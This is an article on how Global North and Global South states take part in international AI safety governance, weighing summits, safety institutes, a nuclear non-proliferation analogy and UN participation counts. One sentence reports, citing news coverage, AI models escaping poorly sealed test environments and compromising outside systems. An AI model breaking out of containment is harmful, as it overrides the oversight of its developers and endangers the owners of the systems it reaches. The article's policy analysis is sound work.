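# Hierarchy and inclusion between Global North and Global South states in international AI safety governance

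## The institutions that make international AI safety rules

International AI safety governance consists of the agreements, institutions and testing practices that governments use to try to prevent AI from causing serious harm across borders. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. A small group of wealthy states, led by the United Kingdom and the United States, started much of it, and critics have argued ever since that poorer countries have too little say. Since 2025, the United Nations and China have each set up new bodies alongside the older ones.

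### Frontier AI and AI safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering chemistry questions, without a separate design for each. Governments took their working definition from the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The agreed text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and adds narrower systems with comparably harmful capabilities. Because the definition refers to "today's" models, a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026, and a developer stays in the category only by paying for the next generation. Few developers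 can afford to, and nearly all of those that can are American or Chinese.

The scope of AI safety is disputed, particularly which harms it should cover. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026), a briefing note for two organisations that work on participation in AI policy, defines AI safety as the technical, institutional and regulatory effort to make AI systems reliable and secure and to prevent harm to individuals, communities, democratic institutions and societies. It defines AI governance as the wider set of norms and institutions through which societies shape the technology. The Bletchley participants acknowledged a similarly wide range of harms but gave most of their attention to the deliberate misuse of frontier models and to such models acting against their makers' intentions. Both accounts centre on preventing serious harm from AI systems.

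The participants at Bletchley wrote that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" but did not argue for it. One argument is that both AI products and the harms they cause can cross borders. A company can train a model in California and sell access to it in Nairobi the same day, and a cyber attack or a pathogen can spread from one country to another. One government has legal authority over the developer, while people everywhere are exposed to the developer's mistakes. The danger of cyber attacks is already real. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), drawing on Reuters, describes cases in which AI models got out of poorly sealed test environments and compromised outside systems. These risks give states a reason to cooperate, but they don't settle which states should make the decisions.

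### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part in the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The original participants included China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, so the declaration was not purely Western.

The participants noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, health, education and justice, and affirmed that fairness, privacy, bias and human rights needed attention. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier systems. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that frontier systems could also amplify disinformation. They said that developers of these systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and named testing and evaluation as ways to meet it.

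The participants also set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing risk-based policies in their own countries, which could differ according to national law and circumstances. They promised to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety. They used the term "developing countries" once, in a sentence welcoming policies that could help those countries build AI capacity and close the development gap.

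The UK government's text of the declaration uses the verbs "resolve", "encourage", "welcome" and "note". The declaration places no legal duty on participants and has no enforcement procedure or permanent secretariat.

### Who does what, and whether it binds anyone

By October 2023, before the Bletchley summit met, there were already more than 50 international initiatives on AI governance, according to a Global Partners Digital count cited by Sengupta. The ones that matter most for safety fall into a few groups.

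South Korea held the second AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and widened the agenda to innovation and inclusivity. France followed with an "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025, and India with an "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit declarations are political statements and are not binding. The New Delhi text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the names of 90 endorsing states, is unusually explicit about this and describes every charter, platform and set of principles in it as "voluntary". Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

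**AI safety institutes** are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced models and advise governments. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as a pivot away from "safety". By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it had no permanent leader, had a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's), and no longer published its research. American companies began sharing details of their models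 with it under a voluntary arrangement.

Nine countries and the European Union coordinate their work on AI measurement and evaluation through a network that dates from 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In 2026 they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. Nobody has to follow such guidance, but measurement still has political significance. NIST (2026), the standards agency to which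 the American institute belongs, announced that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose members are national standards organisations, write technical standards for AI through a joint committee. These standards turn principles such as transparency into requirements an auditor can check, which is the mediating role Sengupta gives them. They are voluntary unless a government writes them into law or a buyer includes them in a contract, in which case they can have more practical force than a summit declaration.

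**The OECD and G7 processes.** The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, adopted a set of non-binding AI principles in 2019 that the G20 later endorsed. In 2024 it absorbed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which began in 2020 under Canadian and French leadership to connect research with policy. GPAI members now take part on equal terms, but a new country can join only if all of them agree. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, launched its Hiroshima process in 2023. The process produced non-binding guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct that encourages developers of advanced AI to report publicly on how they manage risk.

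**The UN panel and Dialogue.** In a 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts from every region, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states. Neither body can impose rules on a state. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) explains that the panel is to assess the evidence and the Dialogue is to turn it into direction for policymakers. Rebecca Finlay heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led a session at the Dialogue, so hers is a supporter's account. The panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. The Dialogue first met the following week in Geneva (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

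On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, which sets WAICO apart from the summits and the institutes' network. According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026), WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, with the aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentions no power to make rules that bind members, and a treaty can create an organisation without giving it that power.

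The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It binds the states that ratify it, but it protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and no inspectors test frontier models under it. The European Union's AI Act is also binding within the EU's jurisdiction.

The size of the remaining gap was debated in October 2026, when around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyber attacks and keep a register of serious incidents. They argued that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough. A few days earlier, according to Report.az, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. The Act may be sufficient for companies that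 sell in Europe, but it does little for countries that have no such law and whose markets are too small to influence developers.

So most of these institutions offer their members a softer kind of influence. Members help decide what counts as a danger and how to measure it, and they may see test results or model details that others do not.

### North, South and Majority

"Global North" and "Global South" are loose political labels. The Global North covers richer, mostly Western-aligned states, and the Global South covers poorer, mostly formerly colonised ones. The labels don't always match location, since Australia is counted in the North and India, which lies entirely in the northern hemisphere, is counted in the South.

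Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) use a third term, "Global Majority", in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They apply it to people and communities that have historically been exploited, racialised or marginalised, and who together make up most of humanity. They keep "Global South" and "Global North" for states and institutions, because they argue that the harms of AI depend more on power than on borders. A marginalised community in Europe may therefore face much the same problem as one in Southeast Asia. It also follows that including a Southern government in negotiations does not guarantee that the people its own institutions neglect will be heard.

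Many different speakers use the label "Global South", usually with a purpose. Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Civil society groups from several countries launched a Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation during the New Delhi summit week, according to the events list of the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data (2026). A senior Swiss official, Bernard Maissen, called New Delhi "the first AI summit in the Global South" in NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India*. His description excludes Seoul, which hosted an earlier summit, from the Global South, although Korea was a Japanese colony until 1945. A 2026 forum of science academies from BRICS countries and their partners, on the theme of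 "Strengthening Global South Cooperation", included Belarus and Russia, a former imperial power, alongside Ethiopia and Nigeria, according to New Kerala's *INSA convenes BRICS Science Academies Forum on AI for sustainable development* (2026).

The labels "Global North" and "Global South" combine wealth, political alignment and colonial history, but several states important to AI would fall into different groups depending on which of these is used.

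- **China** suffered foreign encroachment in the nineteenth century and speaks for developing countries in many UN negotiations. It also builds frontier models. Xinhua put its core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025.
- **India** has the clearest claim of the four, as a former colony with low average incomes. Yet Anthony and colleagues, who count both India and China as Southern, note that these were the only two Southern countries on one list of the ten economies with the most AI start-ups.
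- **Singapore** was a British colony and is now among the richest countries in the world per person. It belongs to the institutes' network, and its minister co-chaired the February 2026 meeting recorded in the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026).
- **The Gulf states** are wealthy and have close security ties to the United States, but they sit with the developing countries in the Group of 77, the bloc through which those countries negotiate at the UN. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were both at Bletchley.

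There is no neutral way to decide whether countries such as China and Singapore belong to the Global South. The South has frontier developers and a treaty organisation of its own if China is included, and neither if it is not. Any general claim about how the South fares in AI governance therefore needs to be checked to see whether it still holds when China or Singapore is classified differently.

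### Unequal power or a ranking of states?

At the Shanghai conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Few governments would publicly disagree, but his complaint applies to two different situations.

On the first view, a few states dominate because they have the laboratories, the chips and the trained evaluators. A country without any of these will have little to contribute to a discussion of how to test a frontier model, so its absence need not imply a judgement about its standing. On this view, the Bletchley text reflects the world as it was in 2023 by assigning heavy responsibilities to those who build the systems and offering help to those who do not.

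On the second reading, the institutions not only reflect unequal power but also rank states, treating some as fit to hold capable AI and make the rules for it, and others mainly as sources of risk or recipients of assistance. The Bletchley passages fit both readings, so their wording cannot show which is right, but the institutions' conduct might. If states differ only in capability, the position of a state that acquires the expertise and the machines should improve roughly in step. If the institutions also rank states, a low-ranked state that makes the same gains should still have to meet conditions that its equals in capability do not, and others should still make decisions on its behalf.

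## Hierarchy among states that are equal in law

All sovereign states are equal in law. The United Nations Charter includes this principle, and in the General Assembly Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's. A hierarchy of states, meaning a lasting ranking in authority or standing, can persist despite this formal equality. Differences in wealth or capability often help produce a hierarchy, but they do not create one on their own.

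### Capability, power over the rules, and standing

Complaints about AI governance tend to conflate three inequalities between states. States are unequal in capability when one has the laboratories, chips and trained staff to build a technology and another does not. They are unequal in power over the rules when one can write, block or escape a rule that another can only accept. They are unequal in standing when other governments presume one fit and another unfit to hold something dangerous, before either has done anything with it. States that differ in capability can still have equal power over the rules and equal standing, so only inequalities in power over the rules and standing amount to hierarchy.

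Slovenia has no AI developer comparable in size to France's Mistral, which builds large general-purpose models. But Slovenia has the same power as France to block a country from joining the Global Partnership on AI, which admits new members only by unanimity, and few people would call Slovenia unfit to hold advanced AI.

A government can have power over international rules while having very little capability. Until October 1971, the government in Taipei held China's permanent seat on the UN Security Council, with a veto, although it governed little more than one island. The government in Beijing governed the mainland and had the atomic bomb from 1964.

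India and Pakistan differed in standing but were similar in the other two respects. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and both had stayed outside the treaty that forbids most states to have them. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, lifted its ban on civil nuclear trade for India and kept it for Pakistan. The two countries had similar weapons, and neither belonged to the group or had a vote on the decision, but the suppliers trusted India more. Some of the distrust of Pakistan was based on conduct, since Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led its uranium enrichment programme, had sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The United States also wanted India as a partner. Distrust based on conduct, which any state could bring on itself, is different from distrust based on a presumption about what kind of state it is, but real cases usually mix the two.

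### The standard of civilisation

Ranking by standing was once an open part of international law. In the nineteenth century European states used a "standard of civilisation" to decide which peoples counted as full members of international society. Gerrit Gong wrote the main history of it in 1984, and Prott (1987), in *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, a review for lawyers, sets out the five requirements that Gong identified in its most developed form:

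1. A civilised state protected life, dignity and property, along with freedom of travel, commerce and religion, especially for foreigners.
2. It had a reasonably efficient bureaucracy and some capacity to defend itself.
3. It followed international law, including the laws of war, and maintained courts and published laws that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike.
4. It kept up permanent diplomatic relations.
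5. It broadly conformed to the customs of "civilised" society, which excluded polygamy, slavery and suttee (the burning of widows).

Gong noticed that this was circular. Europeans took the standard from their own practice, so a country that did things differently failed by definition.

European governments imposed "capitulations" on states that failed to meet their requirements. These arrangements kept European citizens out of local courts, and the governments would not give them up until they judged the local courts and administration good enough. Prott cites the Treaty of Nanking as an example of the treaties behind these arrangements. Britain forced China to sign it by threatening to bombard the city, and it also fixed Chinese tariffs at a low rate. China, Japan and Siam gradually adopted the European requirements, compromising or giving up their own older ideas of what made a country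 civilised.

Nobody ever codified the five criteria, as Barry Buzan points out in *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* (2014). European lawyers generally measured other countries against whatever forms of government prevailed in Europe at the time. The vagueness let them exclude whom they liked, but outsiders could also use it. According to Lai, in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, Japan made full use of the loose language in its campaign for full membership, while China was slower to see its importance. A state could therefore sometimes raise its standing, but only by satisfying the states that had assigned it.

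Gong's comparison of international society to a club, quoted in E-International Relations' *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies*, makes this hierarchy seem milder, since every club has some standard for admission. But the comparison omits an important difference, because someone whom a club turns away can ignore its rules, whereas China had to live under a tariff it had not chosen.

The term "standard of civilisation" fell out of use after 1945, Buzan writes, when the right of self-determination opened membership of international society to nearly all peoples. The statute of the International Court of Justice still requires judges to apply principles "recognized by civilized nations". Gong suggested two successors to the old standard: human rights, and a "standard of modernity" that rates countries by how far they use contemporary technology to raise living standards. Prott considers a norm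 of redistributing wealth less likely to take hold because, although non-Western states have the numbers to pass it in international organisations, the West is strong enough to resist it.

### Great-power privilege and authority by exchange

Gerry Simpson's *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004) traces two kinds of legal inequality since 1815. Under "legalised hegemony", smaller states accept that a few great powers hold special constitutional rights, such as the permanent seats and vetoes that the UN's founders gave to five states. Under "anti-pluralism", states treat certain others as outlaws because of how they govern themselves or behave, and deny them protections that the rest enjoy. Because the first concerns power over the rules and the second concerns standing, a state can be privileged in one way and disfavoured in the other. The Soviet Union, for example, had a veto throughout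 the Cold War, including the years when an American president called it an evil empire.

David Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) gives a more favourable account of hierarchy. Lake treats authority between states as an exchange in which a dominant state provides order, chiefly protection from attack, and subordinate states obey it on some matters and regard its commands as legitimate. He finds that subordinate states spend less on their own defence, which is consistent with their receiving protection in return. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them.

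In Lake's account, a hierarchy does not require a theory of inferior peoples, and it may leave both sides better off. But it is hard to tell whether a state accepted a lower rank or had no choice. China, for example, signed the Treaty of Nanking after losing a war to Britain. In any ranking of states, it therefore matters what the lower-ranked states receive and whether they could have refused without ruin.

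### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states

The nuclear order is the most developed example of legal inequality over a dangerous technology. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

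The non-nuclear states promised not to build or acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian programmes. The five promised not to help anyone else acquire them, to help the others obtain nuclear energy technology, and under Article 6 to pursue "negotiations in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarming. Each of the five can also block any amendment to the treaty, as can any other party that sits on the IAEA's board at the time.

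*A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (Gusterson, 2006), a short paper by an anthropologist of the American weapons laboratories, reports that 187 countries had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by 2006. Israel, India and Pakistan had refused, calling the system "nuclear apartheid", and North Korea had withdrawn. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty have partly kept their commitment to work towards disarmament, but none has disarmed. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, estimates that the two superpowers together held over 60,000 bombs at the peak, and credits bilateral agreements with helping to cut global stockpiles by more than three quarters.

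The treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967 has nothing to do with a state's fitness to hold nuclear weapons. China qualified in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, and Sweden did not. In one respect the rule is harsher than the standard of civilisation, because Japan could reform its courts to meet that standard, but India cannot change the fact that it had not tested a bomb by the cut-off date. The treaty's origins were not especially principled either. Watkins's *The Nuclear Non-Protestation Treaty* describes the superpowers' negotiations as stalling for four years over an American plan to give West German officers access to atomic weapons within a joint NATO force.

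All of this is consistent with inequality in capability, which the strong states then turned into power over the rules. Evidence of a ranking by standing has to come from how people justified the arrangement. Oxford Political Review's *Good Uranium, Bad Uranium* (2022) quotes John Foster Dulles, American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, as saying that "higher civilizations have always maintained their place against lower civilizations" through the weapons they devised. Dulles died in 1959, nine years before the treaty opened for signature, so his remark is evidence of an attitude in Washington rather than of what the negotiators wanted.

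### Gusterson on distrust of poorer states

Hugh Gusterson made the fullest case that such attitudes support the nuclear order in his 1999 article "Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination". He had sketched it in Gusterson (1991), *Orientalism and the Arms Race*, a paper about how Westerners speak of Third World countries "when they try to behave like us". He borrows the term orientalism from the literary critic Edward Said, who argued that Western writers portrayed people in the East as impulsive and treacherous, and themselves as rational and honest. Gusterson identifies four common arguments against letting poorer countries have nuclear weapons. He contends that each assumes "we" can be trusted with the bomb and "they" cannot, an assumption he says the history of the nuclear powers does not support.

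The first argument is that poor countries should not spend their money on nuclear weapons. After India's explosion of 1974, a Washington official remarked, "I don't see how this is going to grow more rice." Gusterson grants that such comments are not necessarily wrong, but he argues that they apply to the United States too. Around the time of India's 1998 tests, the United States spent 4 per cent of its national product on its military, compared with India's 2.8 per cent. It had financed its military budget with debt for most of the previous 25 years, and 36 million Americans lived below the official poverty line. American taxpayers had also heard for decades that nuclear weapons were a bargain. If that is true, a poor country has a reason to buy them.

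Gusterson disputes the argument that deterrence between India and Pakistan is unstable because they are too close together. According to that argument, their missiles would arrive within minutes, so each might fire on a false alarm, while American and Soviet leaders had half an hour to think. Gusterson replies that they had that long only if the missiles were launched from land on the other side of the world. Both superpowers could bring submarines close to each other's coasts, and the United States had stationed Jupiter missiles within short range of the Soviet Union. Later the superpowers fitted accurate missiles with several warheads, each with its own target, which gave both sides a reason to launch before they lost their weapons on the ground. By the 1980s some analysts feared a "use-it-or-lose-it" crisis, so on this comparison the superpowers' deterrence looked less stable than that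 between India and Pakistan.

Another argument is that poorer countries lack the technical skill to keep nuclear weapons safe. Gusterson responds by citing American nuclear accidents. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and in 1966 another collided with its tanker over Spain and scattered plutonium around the village of Palomares.

The last claim is political immaturity, that Third World governments are too fanatical, childish or undemocratic to hold such weapons. Kenneth Adelman, a Reagan administration official, said the real danger was "some miserable Third World country" that might use the bomb from "desperation or incivility". Gusterson returned to this claim in a 2017 talk published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. One arms control analyst had suggested that public opinion would restrain democracies such as Japan and Sweden from going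 nuclear, but would hardly restrain many developing countries. Gusterson pointed out that the United States, Britain and France had all decided to build the bomb without public or legislative debate. He also recalled Richard Nixon's boast to congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and in 25 minutes millions of people would be dead.

Gusterson shows well that the distrust is selective, and that people who shared it often had not checked it against the record of their own governments. He explains less convincingly why the nuclear powers act as they do. *Race, Ethnicity and Nuclear War*, a study of how writers have represented the bomb, endorses the phrase "nuclear apartheid" but denies that ideas about racial maturity are the only or even the main motive. It gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States objected to Soviet missiles close to its mainland, not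 to the pretensions of a small postcolonial island. Gusterson's replies also count against the nuclear powers without showing that other states are any safer. Evidence that American bombs are less safe than Americans suppose does not show that Pakistani bombs are safe. Gusterson recognizes this and concludes that every state should give up its nuclear weapons.

### The defence from numbers

The NPT can still be justified without any view about anyone's maturity. Suppose, for illustration only, that each nuclear-armed state runs a one-in-a-thousand risk every year of an accidental or unauthorised detonation, independently of the others. With *n* such states, each with a yearly risk *p*, the chance of at least one detonation in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This is about 0.9 per cent for nine states and about 3 per cent for thirty, regardless of which states they are. People in countries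 without nuclear weapons gain as much from keeping the number of nuclear-armed states low as people in countries with them, and perhaps more, because they have no say in how those states behave.

Knopf's *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* describes scholars called "proliferation optimists", who think there is virtually no risk of a detonation if more countries obtain nuclear weapons. They also expect deterrence to prevent major conventional wars, and many of them would welcome selective proliferation. If they are right, the NPT denies some states protection they could use. But someone would still have to choose which states may obtain the weapons, which raises the question of standing again.

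The argument from numbers, even if accepted, supports having few nuclear-armed states but does not establish which states they should be. The drafters of the NPT chose the five that already had the bomb because it is easier to stop a state from building a weapon than to take one away. That reason is sensible, but it gives the five an advantage they did nothing to deserve. The disarmament promise in Article 6 is also more than a courtesy, because the argument for India to abstain is equally an argument for France to disarm.

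### Proposals to copy the nuclear order for AI

Several researchers want something similar for AI. The most detailed scheme, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), starts from computing power, or "compute". Developers train frontier models on huge numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Chips are therefore a better bottleneck than uranium equipment.

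Belfield's scheme starts with national regulation. Governments would require developers to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single arithmetic steps), a threshold that would rise over time, and later to assess the risks before starting a run. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. Like the IAEA, it would promote research and share benefits as well as check compliance. Belfield would build it from the AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes, starting with model evaluations and later adding trial inspections of data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement, extending existing export controls, would penalise states without a system of frontier regulation certified by the agency by barring them from importing the most advanced chips. A chip registry, random audits and eventually features built into the hardware would expose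 smuggling. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works of this kind. One is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Under O'Keefe's proposal, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict supplies to states that stayed out. Emery-Xu and colleagues go further, reviving a 1946 American idea that states should hand the dangerous activities over entirely to an international body.

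Any state that meets the conditions could be certified under Belfield's agreement, whereas the NPT classifies states by a date that no later effort can change. This makes the agreement more like the standard of civilisation, which also required a competent bureaucracy and a working system of law. The conditions would concern only conduct if Kenya could pass the same inspection as Japan and then buy chips on the same terms. But the agreement would rank states if suppliers still hesitated to sell to Kenya after it passed, or if the founding members could certify themselves.

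### The charge of stratification

Hatz, citing Emery-Xu and colleagues, observes that any plan that relies on a club of technologically advanced states risks creating or deepening a hierarchy among states. Critics have said the same of the nuclear regime. Sharing benefits only partly addresses this objection, because a state could receive cheap access to AI services and still have no say in which models the club trains or when it stops training.

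The history of nuclear diplomacy suggests that powerful states listen more to objections from their rivals than to those from other states. In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to put atomic energy under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. They infer that rivals will never accept an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. This is good advice for dealing with rivals, but most states are not competing for that lead. The NPT satisfied the two superpowers, yet other states' complaint of nuclear apartheid has outlasted the Cold War. An AI treaty that suited Washington and Beijing could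 likewise leave other states objecting to their unequal treatment.

Defenders of the club can argue from numbers that every additional developer of dangerous models adds a place where a model could be stolen or a test could go wrong. More developers can also mean a closer race, and Stafford and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, find that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. But these risks depend on the number of developers, which a treaty limiting the number of states with frontier AI would not necessarily reduce to one per state. Several of the leading developers are in the United States, so there would still be several if only the United States had frontier AI. The argument therefore also supports having fewer companies in the club's own countries. Belfield wants this too, since the allied partnership would eventually absorb the remaining projects.

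### Which of the old arguments return

Gusterson's four arguments appear unevenly in this literature. The argument from poverty has changed. Belfield expects that only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training, but does not reproach poor countries for wanting it. The argument that deterrence would be unstable is prominent again, but it is now about the great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, worry about the United States and China, and propose a balance in which each power could sabotage another's attempt to win dominance through superintelligence.

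The argument about technical immaturity survives most clearly in the requirement that a state prove its regulation adequate before it may import chips. Gusterson's reply to that argument also applies here. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND and reports that in 2024 no company met the third, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders. These were the leading developers, nearly all in rich countries, so a fair certification scheme would have had to fail its own founders first.

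The idea that some states are politically immature survives in a weaker form in writing on AI strategy. Writers refer to allies, adversaries and "rogue actors", a term that can cover terrorists as well as governments. Nothing in Belfield or in Hatz's review resembles Adelman's remark about miserable countries, but a plan that brings in allies first and adversaries last still ranks states by trust before their conduct with AI is considered. One can defend that order on security grounds, much as *Race, Ethnicity and Nuclear War* explains the American reaction to the missiles in Cuba. The order places China below Japan but gives little indication of where Ghana or Peru belong, since they are neither allies nor adversaries in the sense intended. For most Global South states, the risk is that these plans were made without considering their place in them.

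### Where the comparison breaks down

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be valuable even if the two are not closely similar, because the comparison supplies concepts and warnings, and we learn something even from finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a reply to the many critics who say the two are too different for the comparison to be useful, and it seems right. Three of the differences are directly relevant to the ranking of states.

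A nuclear-weapon state that signs the NPT makes promises about its own arsenal. Frontier AI is built by private companies, so a government that signed an AI treaty would be making promises about firms with their own plans and shareholders, and most governments have no such firms. Belfield estimates that international rules could focus on five to ten of the largest companies. Under such a treaty, those companies would be the holders of the technology and everyone else, including governments, would be non-holders, though a few governments would be closer to the companies than the rest.

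The ease of copying matters even more. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and hard to make, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy or a developer can publish for anyone to download. Controls on chips can slow the training of new models and the large-scale running of old ones, but they cannot recall copies already made. Ideas also leak. Ord, another author in Hatz's review, studied the wartime atomic project and concluded that even with the security of Los Alamos, AI rivals would stay close behind. Belfield accepts that the scheme becomes much less useful if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduce the need for concentrated chips. An order that allows only a few holders would therefore be harder to maintain than the nuclear one, and a fixed date would be useless as a dividing line because the frontier keeps moving.

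For poorer states, the most important difference between nuclear technology and AI is civilian use. The NPT could offer them reactors in exchange for giving up bombs because a country can produce nuclear power without building weapons. Some facilities, such as enrichment plants, can serve both purposes, but inspectors could monitor them. By contrast, the useful and dangerous capabilities of a general-purpose AI model are largely the same. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software in order to repair it can also find it in order to attack. States that gave up nuclear weapons lost a means of war, but states that went without frontier AI could also lose medicine, research and income, so a club that asked this of other countries would owe them much more than the five nuclear-weapon states promised under the NPT.

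## Who takes part in making the rules, and how it is counted

A government can take part in making a rule in stronger and weaker ways. Critics of international AI governance often begin by counting the countries missing from it, but most published counts record only the weakest form of participation.

### Four rungs of participation

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American planning expert, drew a ladder of participation to show how city governments could consult residents without giving them any power. A ladder with fewer rungs is enough to describe how states take part in negotiations over AI.

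1. **Presence.** The state has a delegate in the room, or its name on the text.
2. **Voice.** Its delegates can propose or contest wording while the text is still open.
3. **Vote.** Its consent counts towards the decision, either in a ballot or because it could block a consensus.
4. **Capacity to produce evidence.** It has the people and machines to test an AI system or document a harm, so it can bring findings that others have to answer.

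A state normally has to be present to speak or vote, but its capacity to produce evidence is partly independent of whether it does any of these. A country can vote on a standard for testing models without ever having tested one, and it then relies on other countries to tell it which tests work. A country with good testers can influence a meeting where it has no vote.

### The UN's count

The most quoted figures come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the Secretary-General convened in 2023. The group took seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 UN member states had endorsed or joined each of them:

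- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI Principles (2019)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

Seven countries took part in all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries took part in none, and these were concentrated in three of the UN's five regional groups. The remaining 68 took part in some, 44 of them in only one or two.

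| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

Only six African states took part in any of the listed initiatives. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended the Bletchley summit, South Africa belongs to the G20, Egypt adheres to the OECD AI Principles, and Senegal joined the Global Partnership on AI.

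Six of the seven items record an endorsement, which shows only that the endorser was present. The exception is the Council of Europe's drafting group, whose participants could argue over the text.

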